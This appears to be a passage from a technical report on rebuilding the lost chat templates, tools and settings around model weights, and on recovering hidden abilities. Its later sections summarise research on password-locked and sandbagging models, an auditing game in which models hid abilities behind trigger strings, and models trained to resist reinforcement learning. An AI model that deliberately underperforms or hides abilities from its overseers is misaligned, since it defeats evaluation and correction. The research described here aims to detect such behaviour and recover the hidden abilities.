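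After the release of K2 Thinking, users often reported odd benchmark scores. Moonshot traced a significant share of them to the wrong sampling settings. It then made its own service require a temperature of 1.0 and a set sampling cut-off in thinking mode, and check that users' software sent the model's earlier reasoning back. Some differences between its service and other hosts remained, and when Moonshot tested more hosts, it found that such differences were widespread.

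| Test | What it checks | Moonshot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | whether the host enforces the required settings | a host must pass before the other tests |
| OCRBench | image input, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | how the host prepares varied images | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | faults that build up over long outputs | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | whether calls come at the right time with valid arguments | agreement with Moonshot's service |
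| SWE-Bench | a complete coding agent | not given |

The mathematics test allows up to 98,304 tokens, partly to catch errors in the serving software's cache of its work on earlier tokens. Such errors, and the damage from storing weights at low precision, may not appear in a short answer. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each, which would not be a great burden for a serious investigation.

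Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it benefits when customers distrust other hosts. Its published settings and scores are still useful because others can rerun most of the tests. They cannot rerun the coding test, which is the closest to an agent's real work, because Moonshot has not released it.

### The leaked miqu model

These engineers all knew which model they had and who had made it. The closest public case to a model found without its developer began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. An anonymous user posted a link on the message board 4chan the same day. The weights were *quantised*, or stored at reduced precision to save space.

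Miqu Dev had added a short note, *miqu 70b*, containing most of what a working harness needed for a chat model of early 2024 without tools. In it, Miqu Dev gave the prompt format as Mistral's, with an example of where the markers go, and warned against duplicating the opening marker. Miqu Dev also asked users not to change the position settings, because the model was set up for texts of about 32,000 tokens. The note included the only sampling settings Miqu Dev had tested.

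The format also hinted at the model's origin. As VentureBeat reported, Mistral, a French developer, used the same format, and users guessed that "miqu" might stand for "Mistral quantized". Neither clue was strong, since anyone can copy a format or choose a misleading name. According to Dataconomy (2024), people on X and LinkedIn speculated about the model's origin until Mistral settled the question.

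Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked miqu. He described it as a quantised copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. He did not say that it was Mistral-Medium, which Mistral offered only through its own service, though some people took his statement that way. Mistral-Medium was therefore not a reliable standard for how well miqu should perform.

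People had little trouble running the leaked Mistral model. Second State's *Run the leaked Mistral Medium, miqu-1-70b. Easy!* (2024) explains that the company's software already supported Mistral's chat template, so users only had to download the model and select the template. Second State then asked a heavily compressed version a trick question about apples, and it answered correctly. One correct answer is almost no evidence of ability, but other users ran proper benchmarks.

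TechBriefly (2024) quotes a user who measured the leaked model miqu at 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, higher than every model except GPT-4. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* collects early community tests in which miqu mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly released model, and sometimes beat Mistral-Medium. These tests were informal, but they show that outsiders could get strong results from leaked, compressed weights within days.

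Some tests worked without a chat template. A user called 152334H converted the files back to a higher-precision number format, which makes them easier to use but can't restore lost detail. The converted model scored 74.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 70.4% on school mathematics problems. The published test command doesn't apply a chat template. These scores fit the earlier evidence that short exam questions can work well as plain text. But 152334H did not report scores with the template, so the results can't show how much it mattered.

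Miqu is an encouraging case, but an unusually easy one, because the format came with the files and popular software already supported it. Without Miqu Dev's note, users would have had to guess the format, though Mistral's would probably have been among the first few they tried.

### Formats written as programs

Formats have become more complicated since then. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for it on 27 July. The model came without a Jinja template, and a Python program called encoding_k3.py turns messages into model input instead. A contributor to Moonshot AI's model repository pointed out that software that expects a template therefore finds none.

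Within hours of the release, other users had their own template. The contributor compared its output with that of Moonshot's program and found that the two never matched exactly when a conversation declared tools. The template could therefore seem to work in ordinary chat and still give an agent the wrong input.

The contributor then wrote another version and compared it with the original on 24,000 randomly generated conversations. All of them matched, although tool arguments that arrive as a JSON string remained a known exception. But when another user tried it in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, it crashed after a tool result because a variable's name clashed with a built-in function. Renaming the variable fixed the crash. These people needed several attempts even though they had the original program to copy and check against.

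According to the contributor, Moonshot's program skips any message with the role "developer", which OpenAI now prefers to "system" in its interface. If an operator puts the agent's instructions in such a message, the model never receives them and the software reports no error.

Like Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came without a Jinja template. DeepSeek provided Python scripts and test cases instead. vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, has users select an encoder built into vLLM. An investigator who finds a recent model without a template file therefore shouldn't assume it is a base model, because the format may have been in a small script that nobody copied.

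Finding the template in the recovered file isn't always enough either. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user reported that many models behaved oddly in Ollama, another program for running models locally. The user's copy of Gemma 4 contained the full template, but Ollama had received a generic 159-byte one. It covered a system message, a user message and the start of a reply, but not tools or reasoning. Someone replied that the cause was a faulty conversion between template languages, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The user gave no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

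### Finding the fault without a reference

In the Kimi K2 and gpt-oss cases, people looked for a fault because they had a better score to compare against. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had published 1,286 successful calls, and for gpt-oss, other hosts had reached 93.3%. Without a better score, an error like this may never be found, so the known cases can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. They probably leave out many of the cases most like a recovered model.

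If Moonshot had closed before anyone tested Kimi K2 on vLLM, an investigator would have had 218 successful tool calls from 4,000 requests and no idea how many to expect. Even on Moonshot's service, two-thirds of the requests ended without a tool call. The investigator would naturally have concluded that Kimi K2 seldom used tools.

Some of the tests that exposed these faults don't need an outside reference. The vLLM engineer found the missing generation prompt by running the same requests through the ordinary chat interface and as strings prepared by hand. An investigator who has the template, or a good guess at it, can do the same. If the results differ greatly, at least one setup must be wrong.

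Running the weights in several serving programs is also a useful check, but agreement is convincing only if the programs don't share the same fault. Willison believed that most of the hosts that scored 93.3% were using the latest vLLM, in which case their results were not independent. The result from Cerebras, which he believed had its own software, was stronger confirmation. Comparisons should also allow for harmless differences. When 152334H gave the same prompt to the converted miqu model and the original quantised one, the replies began with nearly the same sentence and then diverged.

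The outputs may also contain signs of a fault. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) sorts failed tool calls partly by what appears in the response. If the model's raw tool-call markup appears in the reply to the user, or its final answer ends up in the reasoning section, the parser probably caused the failure. Groq reports in a thread on its forum, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, that its service now tries to detect failed tool calls and return an error so that the user's program can try again.

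None of these checks would reveal that Moonshot's service had an Enforcer. An investigator who saw the model calling tools it had not been offered might reasonably conclude that it had always been unreliable. Logs from the original service could correct that mistake. If they contained thousands of tool calls and none to an unavailable tool, part of the lost harness had probably been blocking such calls.

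## Rebuilding the lost harness from weights and logs

Without a developer's template or help, an investigator would have to work out the format and the tools from the weights and any surviving logs. The closest published example concerns OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI released the weights and documented the message format, but did not release the harness it used for its agent scores. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) describes building a substitute, partly by observing which tools the model called when the prompt offered none.

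### 860 calls to a missing tool

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses an open-source harness, lists it at 26%. This 36-point gap is unusually large. Guo and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4 at 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 72.7% in Anthropic's own scaffold, and Mavrin gives 56.4% and 68.0% for Devstral Small 2, a coding model from Mistral. A wrong reasoning setting couldn't explain the whole gap for gpt-oss-120b, since OpenAI measured 47.9% even at low effort.

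In the leaderboard's logs, the model had called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the harness didn't define one. If the model were hallucinating tools at random, it would not keep using the same name whenever it edited a file. Mavrin concluded that OpenAI had trained the model with this tool. He copied apply_patch from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public, and this kind of failure disappeared.

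OpenAI's model card gives only a partial hint. It says that training covered a browsing tool, a Python tool and developer-defined functions, and that the coding tests used a terminal tool similar to the one in Codex, but it doesn't mention apply_patch.

### Finding the other trained-in tools

If OpenAI had trained the model with one undocumented tool, it might have used others. Mavrin looked for them in seven steps:

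1. He extracted 5,683 examples from raw agent logs, each linking an intention, the model's reasoning and the tool it called.
2. He gave the model 651 reasoning passages without any tool definitions and recorded what it tried to call. It called container.exec, which runs shell commands, in 4.8% of cases, repo_browser.print_tree in 3.4% and repo_browser.apply_patch in 1.2%.
3. He wrote prompts for four groups of tools and drew 240 samples to find the names of their arguments.
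4. He defined the tools he had found and compared how often the model called them with and without the definitions.
5. He asked the model 160 times to list the repo_browser tools, then compared its lists with the calls it had made in the earlier steps.
6. He told the model 405 times to call a particular tool by name. It made a call in 334 of those samples, and he used these to work out the standard arguments.
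7. He asked the model another 405 times to describe a tool's arguments in words, and discarded any that did not appear in real calls.

Such a search needs many samples because the rates in the second step are low. If a tool appears in 1.2% of responses, a search with 100 prompts has about a 30% chance of missing it.

The fifth step separated real tools from invented ones. When asked for a list, the model named more than 170 repo_browser tools, most of which appeared in under 2% of its answers. Mavrin counted a tool as real only if the model also called it unprompted somewhere in 1,201 samples without tool definitions.

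| Tool | Share of lists that named it | Calls without a definition | Mavrin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| print_tree | 28.1% | 101 | real |
| search | 34.4% | 11 | real |
| open_file | 44.4% | 3 | real |
| apply_patch | 2.5% | 8 | real |
| read_file | 25.0% | 1 | probably another name for open_file |
| list_files | 10.6% | 2 | probably another name for print_tree |
| delete_file | 8.8% | 0 | invented |
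| write_file | 7.5% | 0 | invented |

The model's lists of its tools were unreliable. delete_file appeared in them more than three times as often as apply_patch, the tool the model was trying to use in the 860 failed calls. An investigator who relied on asking a recovered model what tools it had would have built several useless ones and probably left out the most important one.

However, some of the verdicts are based on very few calls. Three calls to open_file and two to list_files can't show that one is a real tool and the other an alias. Mavrin's better evidence is that the alternative names took the same arguments as the main tools, and that the model stopped using those names once he defined the main tools. The verdict on delete_file is also less certain than it looks. None of his four groups of prompts was about deleting files, so the model had little reason to call such a tool.

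When describing each tool, the model also invented between three and ten plausible arguments, such as "encoding" or "recursive", that it never used. All 108 of its real calls to print_tree included a path, and 99% included a depth. It made only 32 calls to open_file, of which 72% included a path and 78% a starting line, so the exact form of that tool is less clear.

### The harmony format

The model also needs to receive the tools in the right format. OpenAI documents the harmony format in a guide for people who write their own serving software. Each message consists of a start marker, a header that gives the speaker's role, a separator, the content and an end marker, in that order.

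The header of each message the model writes also names one of three channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most function calls, and "final" for the answer. To call a function, the model puts the function's name in the header as the recipient and the arguments in the content. It then writes a call marker in place of the usual end marker, and the call marker signals the software to stop generating and run the function. The result comes back as a message whose role is the function's name.

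Most serving programs give developers a more common interface, Chat Completions, instead of direct access to these messages, and convert between the two. Mavrin argues that the conversion loses information, so his harness writes and reads harmony tokens itself, using OpenAI's published library. He built the rest on mini-SWE-agent. When the model produces a malformed call, the harness lets it retry up to ten times.

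The same basic agent performs badly with gpt-oss when it uses a standard chat format. In *RECUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) removed the working code from Python files and tested models on rewriting the files. Under mini-SWE-agent, gpt-oss-20b averaged 25.60 format errors per task. When they added tools that show how other files use the missing code, the model still averaged 25.28 errors and never called them. The three other models they tested with these tools all scored higher than they had without them.

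Hong and colleagues call gpt-oss-20b fundamentally incompatible with mini-SWE-agent. Mavrin's results suggest that the problem is limited to the message format and tools, since his harness changed those but kept mini-SWE-agent's simple design.

The position of the tool definitions also mattered. Mavrin first put them in the developer message, which carries the application's instructions, and the model still didn't call the tools reliably. It called them reliably after he moved the definitions to the system message. This fits OpenAI's guide, which puts ordinary functions in the developer message but the built-in browser and Python tools in the system message. If OpenAI trained the model with print_tree and the others as built-in tools, their definitions would have been in the system message during training.

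| Prompt | Tool | Called without a definition | Called with a definition in the system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| explore the code | print_tree | 29.4% | 98.6% |
| search the code | search | 3.8% | 58.8% |
| read code | open_file | 1.2% | 21.2% |

Mavrin doesn't report call rates for definitions in the developer message, so the table shows the effect of defining the tools in the right place, but not the effect of the move alone. The 21.2% for open_file doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. When the prompt gave both a file path and line numbers, the model called open_file 60% of the time. With less specific prompts, it usually began by listing the directory.

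### How close the scores came

With the recovered tools and the harmony format, Mavrin's scores for gpt-oss-20b were very close to OpenAI's:

| Test | OpenAI | Mavrin | 95% interval for Mavrin's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2% to 64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3% to 57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5% to 95.0% |

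The agreement is a little less exact than it appears. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 software tasks, while Mavrin used all of them. Depending on how many of the other 23 tasks his agent solved, his high-effort score on OpenAI's set could be anywhere from about 58.5% to 63.3%. At high effort, he also restarted attempts that overflowed the context window until the agent reached a final answer, and OpenAI may not have done the same. He reports no such restarts at medium effort, so that comparison is more direct. Even so, a badly mismatched harness would be very unlikely to come this close on all three tests.

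The mathematics result also shows how much tools can matter on a test that doesn't strictly need them. In OpenAI's own results for gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, tools raised the score from 37.1% to 57.5% at low effort, from 72.1% to 90.4% at medium and from 91.7% to 98.7% at high. High effort without tools scored almost the same as medium effort with them, so an investigator who measured about 91% could not tell from the score alone whether the tools were working.

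### Why a real recovery would be harder

Mavrin's paper is a single-author preprint. He changed the tools and the message format together, so his results don't show how much each contributed. The gap that prompted the work, between 26% and 62.4%, is between two scores for gpt-oss-120b, but he ran his harness only on gpt-oss-20b. He assumed, reasonably but without testing it, that the smaller model would score no higher than 26% on the leaderboard. The same repair would probably help the larger model, but these results don't show whether it would recover all 36 points.

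He also had help that might not exist for a lost model. OpenAI had documented harmony and published a library for it, so he did not have to discover any of its markers himself. The code for apply_patch was available in Codex, and he had published scores to aim for.

A matching score doesn't prove that he rebuilt OpenAI's harness, either, because a model can solve the same share of tasks with different file tools. This matters mainly for judging past performance, since the original tools might have allowed actions that the substitutes don't.

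His search for tools could still work on other models. It needs the weights, realistic prompts and a message format in which the model can call a tool. If the format is also missing, the investigator has to recover at least part of it first.

### Finding the trained markers

The tokenizer file, if it survives, is the obvious place to start because it lists the names of the special tokens. The tokenizer for gpt-oss has reserved entries with names such as "start", "channel", "message" and "call", from which an engineer could guess much of harmony's structure. But many tokenizers also contain dozens or even thousands of reserved entries that the developer never used, and the list doesn't distinguish them from the ones that were used.

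The weights can help show which markers a developer used. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed ways to find tokens that rarely or never appeared in a model's training data. They were looking for "glitch tokens", which can make a model produce nonsense, but the same measurements can be applied to markers.

Every token has a row of numbers, called an *embedding*, in the model's input matrix. Training text changes a row only if it contains that row's token. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, so the row of a token that never appears shrinks towards zero. If $E_{\text{in},i}$ is the row for token $i$, a very small length $\lVert E_{\text{in},i} \rVert$ suggests that the token never appeared in the training text.

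Most models have a second matrix for choosing the next token. Here, every training step affects every row. Training pushes the rows of tokens that are never the right answer in the same direction, which makes them resemble one another. Land and Bartolo take the average row $u$ of some tokens known to be unused and measure how far each token's row points away from it:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{out},i} \cdot u}{\lVert E_{\text{out},i} \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}.$$

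A value near zero suggests that the model never had to write token $i$ in training.

Land and Bartolo checked both measures on OLMo v1.7, an open model whose training data is public. The measures tracked how often each token appeared in that data, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. They then tested suspicious tokens by asking the model to repeat them, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. Testing the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary found 175 of the 191 tokens found by testing all of it.

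For a chat template, the two matrices are most useful together. Software normally inserts the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model only receives it as input, so its token could have a well-trained input row and an output row that looks unused. A marker that ends the assistant's turn should look trained in both matrices, because the model has to generate it. Land and Bartolo found a clear example of the first pattern in AI21's Jamba model. Of its special tokens, 1,542 were untrained and only one, which marks the start of a text, was trained. The model produced that token with a probability of at most about one in 100 million, so a test based only on the model's output would have wrongly marked it as unused.

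Some tokens seem to have been trained by accident. Land and Bartolo often found signs of training in a "mask" token they expected to be unused, probably because web pages and code about language models contain the token's name and some tokenizers convert that name into the real token. A trained row is therefore a reason to try a marker, but it doesn't prove that the marker belongs to the template.

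The method also depends on how the developer trained the model. Models that share one matrix for input and output have no separate input measure. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so the lengths of its input rows were uninformative. Even when the measures work well, they can show which markers the developer used but not their order.

If the tokenizer is missing too, the investigator can't yet turn text into input, because the weights have a numbered row for each token but don't record its text. The number of rows is a first clue, with 201,088 for gpt-oss, for example, and 32,000 for both Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Developers often reuse or extend existing tokenizers, as Qwen and Meta did with one of OpenAI's, so there may be only a few candidates. The model should assign ordinary text a far higher probability with the right tokenizer than with a wrong one.

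Under-trained tokens can also suggest which family a model belongs to, and that family's template is then the first to try. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral-Medium failed to repeat strings that were under-trained in Llama 2. This supported the suspicion that Mistral-Medium, like miqu, came from Llama 2. Mistral's large model sometimes responded to similar prompts with special tokens, including one for tool calls, that later appeared in the tokenizer of an openly released Mistral model.

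### Sampling from a bare opening

Once an investigator has some likely markers, the model's own continuations can suggest how they fit together. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, write the input to a chat model as

$$x = T_{\text{pre}} \oplus q \oplus T_{\text{post}},$$

where $q$ is the user's question, $T_{\text{pre}}$ and $T_{\text{post}}$ are the parts of the template before and after it, and $\oplus$ joins them. They gave the model only $T_{\text{pre}}$. For the chat version of Llama 3, this was a marker, the word "user" and a second marker. The model continued with a question of the kind a user might ask and then a token that ended the turn.

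Xu and colleagues used this to collect 4 million requests with answers as training data. They say it works on models including Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, and that it can work even when the developer did not train the model to predict users' messages. Sampling also takes little compute. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they generated the requests for a dataset of 3 million conversations in 1.55 hours on four graphics chips.

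They already knew the correct opening, but an investigator would have to find it by running the method in reverse. The investigator could try several markers and role names, sample a few hundred continuations from each and leave the special tokens visible in the output. Given a good candidate, the model should write a plausible request and then regularly produce the same end marker. If the software doesn't stop at that marker, the model may go on to write the header of the assistant's turn, which would supply the next part of the template.

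In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) show that these continuations can stay very close to the training data. They sampled from OLMo 2 13B and Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, whose developers had published the data used in later training. OLMo 2 reproduced one arithmetic question with the same numbers and most of the same explanation, changing mainly the wrong answer options. Given the first part of its template, Open-Reasoner-Zero consistently wrote a question, then its reasoning, then an answer. Some of the questions were exact copies of ones used in its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task.

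This last result could matter for agents, because developers teach tool use largely through reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had raised the probability of some questions from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. Tool definitions repeated through millions of practice tasks might be easier to extract than a single mathematics question. An investigator could test this by sampling from the opening of a system message instead of a user message, though neither team reports trying it.

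The text a model generates is, on its own, weak evidence about which opening is correct. Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 with either the proper user opening or a bare start-of-text token, and measured how closely each continuation matched the nearest training example in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.892 with the user opening and 0.857 with the bare token. That difference is real but small, and an investigator without the training data couldn't calculate either average.

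The content of a sample can also be misleading about whose turn it is. When Qwen2.5 was given the opening of a user turn, one sample was a normal question about a Python error, while another began "Okay, so I need to figure out", as if the model were already reasoning through an answer. Regular use of the same special tokens across many samples would be more convincing than any single text that reads like a user's message. Later turns may be less reliable, since Xu and colleagues found that their models, especially the smaller one, sometimes failed to write as the user in longer conversations.

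### Comparing templates on logged replies

Logs from the original deployment allow a more direct test. Suppose they contain users' messages and the model's replies but not the finished strings the model received. The investigator can format the messages with each candidate template and calculate how probable the model finds the logged replies. For a template $T$, the total is

$$\ell(T) = \sum_{c} \sum_{t} \log P\big(y_{c,t} \mid T(h_c),\, y_{c,<t}\big),$$

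where $h_c$ is the history of conversation $c$ before the reply, and $y_{c,t}$ is token $t$ of the reply. The sum should cover only the words of the reply, because templates add different numbers of markers. A template close to the original should give a higher total.

Small differences per token can add up quickly. As an invented example, suppose template A gives the logged replies an average log probability of −0.85 per token and template B gives −0.88. The unit is the *nat*, which comes from using natural logarithms. A difference of 0.03 nats means that a typical token is only about 3% more probable under A. Over 20,000 logged tokens, it comes to

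$$20{,}000 \times 0.03 = 600 \text{ nats}.$$

The logs come out $e^{600}$ times more probable under A than under B, but this doesn't make A certain, because both templates may be slightly wrong and the tokens within a conversation are dependent. For example, if the lost system prompt told the model to give short answers, omitting it changes the probabilities throughout every reply. Template A might then score higher because its default system prompt also asks for short answers, even if its markers are wrong.

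It is safer to treat each conversation as one observation. Suppose the 20,000 tokens come from 100 conversations with 200 reply tokens each. Template A leads by an average of 6 nats per conversation. If that lead has a standard deviation of 20 nats across conversations, the standard error of the average is $20/\sqrt{100} = 2$. A lead of three standard errors is good evidence for A, though much weaker than a factor of $e^{600}$. If the standard deviation were 60 nats, the lead would be only one standard error and could easily be due to chance. If the same number of tokens came from four long agent sessions, the investigator would have little idea how much the lead varies.

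An investigator who tries many templates should choose the best one on half of the conversations and check it on the other half. The winner may still be wrong, since it has only beaten the other candidates. To test for this, the investigator can generate new replies to the logged messages and compare their average log probability with that of the original replies. If the template, system prompt and sampling settings are right, the two averages should be close. If the logged replies are much less probable, the reconstruction is still missing something important.

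The same calculation can compare possible system prompts or reasoning settings, and the logs can also help narrow down the sampling settings. If the rest of the harness is right, a logged token far down the model's list would rule out a strict cut-off that allowed only the most probable tokens. None of this works without the exact version of the weights, since further training or heavy compression also changes the probabilities. Neither Mavrin nor the two teams that sampled from bare openings used likelihoods to recover a lost template, so their work doesn't show how accurate this would be on real logs.

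### Parts that leave no trace in the weights

All these methods depend on what the model was trained on. If a company bought or downloaded a finished model and wrote its own agent around it, the weights contain no trace of that agent. Only logs or other records could show what the company built.

| Part of the harness | Trace in the weights | Logs that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn markers and channels | yes, if the developer trained with them | finished input strings |
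| Names and arguments of trained-in tools | yes | tool calls, including failed ones |
| Program code of any tool | no | tool results, which show what the code did |
| Phrase that switches reasoning on | yes | system messages |
| A customer's system prompt and own tools | no, unless used in training | finished input strings |
| Sampling settings | no | saved requests, or estimates from many replies |
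| Rules for shortening a long history | usually no | successive inputs from one session |
| Retries, parallel attempts and output filters | no | server records that include rejected outputs |

From the weights, Mavrin could learn that print_tree takes a path and a depth, but he still had to write a program that lists a directory. He had no way to know whether the original program left out hidden files or cut off its output after 200 lines. A few sessions of logged tool results might show both.

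Retries and parallel attempts are harder to detect and can matter a great deal. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task in 20% of attempts, and its original service made eight independent attempts and used a reliable test to pick a correct one. The service would have succeeded in

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^8 \approx 83\%$$

of cases. Even with a perfect template and all the right tools, an investigator who makes one attempt per task will measure about 20%. If the server's records show eight requests for every answer delivered, the missing part is easy to identify and to rebuild.

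## Experiments that recover hidden abilities by training or prompting the model

An investigator who can't rebuild the harness can try to adapt the model instead. A few worked examples, placed in the prompt or used for fine-tuning, may bring out an ability in whatever harness is available. But the investigator can't tell from the new score how much ability is still hidden. A model whose score rises from 15% to 40% may have reached its limit, or it may be capable of 60%.

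Model organisms avoid this problem because researchers hide the ability themselves. They know the unlocked model's score, so they can measure how much of it a method recovers and how often the method fails.

### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. For each problem $x$, the training data contained two kinds of example:

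$$(x,\ \text{weak answer}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\text{password} + x + \text{password},\ \text{strong answer}).$$

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password so that the model wouldn't respond to just any odd sentence. In the programming experiments, the locked model had seven billion parameters, and a model with one billion wrote the weak answers. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models on mathematics, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and code critiques, which explain why a piece of code is wrong.

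On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning the locked models without the password on one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so each example contains less information and is easier to memorise.

In one variation, the lock was the format of the problem: the model solved mathematics problems well in English with standard notation and badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. A few good examples in Spanish were enough to fix this, although the model had seen no correct answers in that format during locking. Swapping the two formats gave the same result. This is fairly close to losing a chat template, since the model has a skill in one format and the investigator has to test it in another.

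### Where recovery fell short

When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on reference critiques, its code critiques never returned to their unlocked level. Training on critiques written by the strong model closed almost the whole gap. The reference critiques were probably a poor match for what the strong model could do, because it had learned to write better ones through reinforcement learning.

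This gives an investigator a good reason to look for successful outputs in the original logs. The model wrote them itself, so they match its style and demonstrate nothing beyond its original ability. The investigator would have to keep the logged tasks out of the test.

Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, worked less well. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their unlocked scores, however many examples they received. This seriously limits the method for studying a very capable model, because good demonstrations may be hard to find.

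Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can write good answers but a program can recognise them. In one version, the locked model made 640 attempts per round and was then trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded. The method did poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated the one-billion-parameter model, which hardly ever found a correct solution.

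The arithmetic shows why. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that 640 attempts include no success is

$$0.999^{640} \approx 53\%,$$

so about half of the rounds would have nothing worth reinforcing. A broken harness can be worse than this. If the parser rejects every tool call, every attempt scores zero, and no amount of reinforcement learning will help until someone repairs the parser.

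The locks in these experiments were added by a short period of fine-tuning. A lock that is present from the start of training can be harder to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models this way on a toy task, and unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models locked afterwards, though the total was still small.

Later studies have mostly also found that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities better than prompting does. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods on password-locked models, and the fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026). Jang and colleagues also trained models to resist reinforcement learning by avoiding successful attempts, and found that supervised training on examples still recovered the ability quickly.

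### An audit in which the evaluators didn't know the answer

The researchers in these experiments knew that the model was hiding something, but an investigator with a recovered model doesn't know whether it is. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this harder situation at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by performing below it.

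A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they underperformed unless the input contained a password. A blue team had to find those two. It received the weights, the tokenizer and transcripts of the tests, which is roughly what an investigator might recover. It also had a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, that it knew was not sandbagging. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours without training the models and another 80 with training allowed. The table gives its stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

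| Model | What the red team had made | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | a 70-billion-parameter model that imitated Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | the same original model, underperforming only on security exercises with tools | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | an honest model that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | an honest model that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
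| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model of five correctly before training and two after it. (It probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.)

Both passwords were in parts of the input that a recovery could easily lose. Cedar's was a string of reserved special tokens before the system prompt. Oak's was the indentation of its tool definitions. The model underperformed with the usual four spaces and scored 13 percentage points higher with two. These results show that a small detail of the harness can control an ability if training has tied the two together, but they don't show that ordinary models are this sensitive to indentation, because the red team chose these locks to be hard to find.

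Prompting badly misled the blue team. The team tried solved examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for unusually large improvements. Honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. Cedar gained less from prompting than the honest Yew did.

Yew also shows the danger of overestimating a model. The blue team assumed the untrusted models were stronger than its reference model, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious. Someone who recovers a very large file could likewise assume the model is strong and spend months searching for an ability it never had.

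Training restored much more performance. For each test, the blue team fine-tuned the model many times over on one transcript of Claude Opus solving a task, then kept the version with the highest score. This recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's security exercises, but the researchers tried it after the game, and the score rose by 35 or 36 points (the paper gives both figures).

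Training on a different task was less reliable. One science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the security exercises by 17 points. Oak showed no such transfer from reasoning or programming examples, and the blue team wrongly concluded from this that Oak was honest. An investigator who trains a recovered model on convenient tasks and sees no improvement elsewhere could make the same mistake.

After the game, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the weights, in case it disrupted the lock more than the ability. On average, the best noisy version scored about 9% above the starting score where the model was underperforming and about 4% above it elsewhere. Results varied too much for this to be conclusive in any single case.

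### Harder model organisms in 2026

A model whose hidden ability can be recovered with one demonstration is a weak test of recovery methods. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attempt to build a model that provides a stronger test. The model checks code for flaws, reports those that a weaker reviewer would also find and withholds the rest.

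Finke and colleagues compared the new model with their own versions of earlier designs. The password-locked model partly resisted prompting but did not resist training. Fine-tuning on unrelated data also undid the early versions of the new model. A later version resists this better, although they rate its resistance to training as only partial.

Their check that the ability still exists is also useful when a model isn't deliberately sandbagging. They counted how often the model's reasoning, which its overseer can't see, identified the flaw that the final answer left out. If a recovered model's reasoning repeatedly contains the right answer but the scored output doesn't, the model has the ability and the problem arises after the reasoning.

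### Measuring how close an ability is

The number of demonstrations is only a rough guide to how accessible an ability is, because one example can contain much more information than another. Several researchers have looked for better measures.

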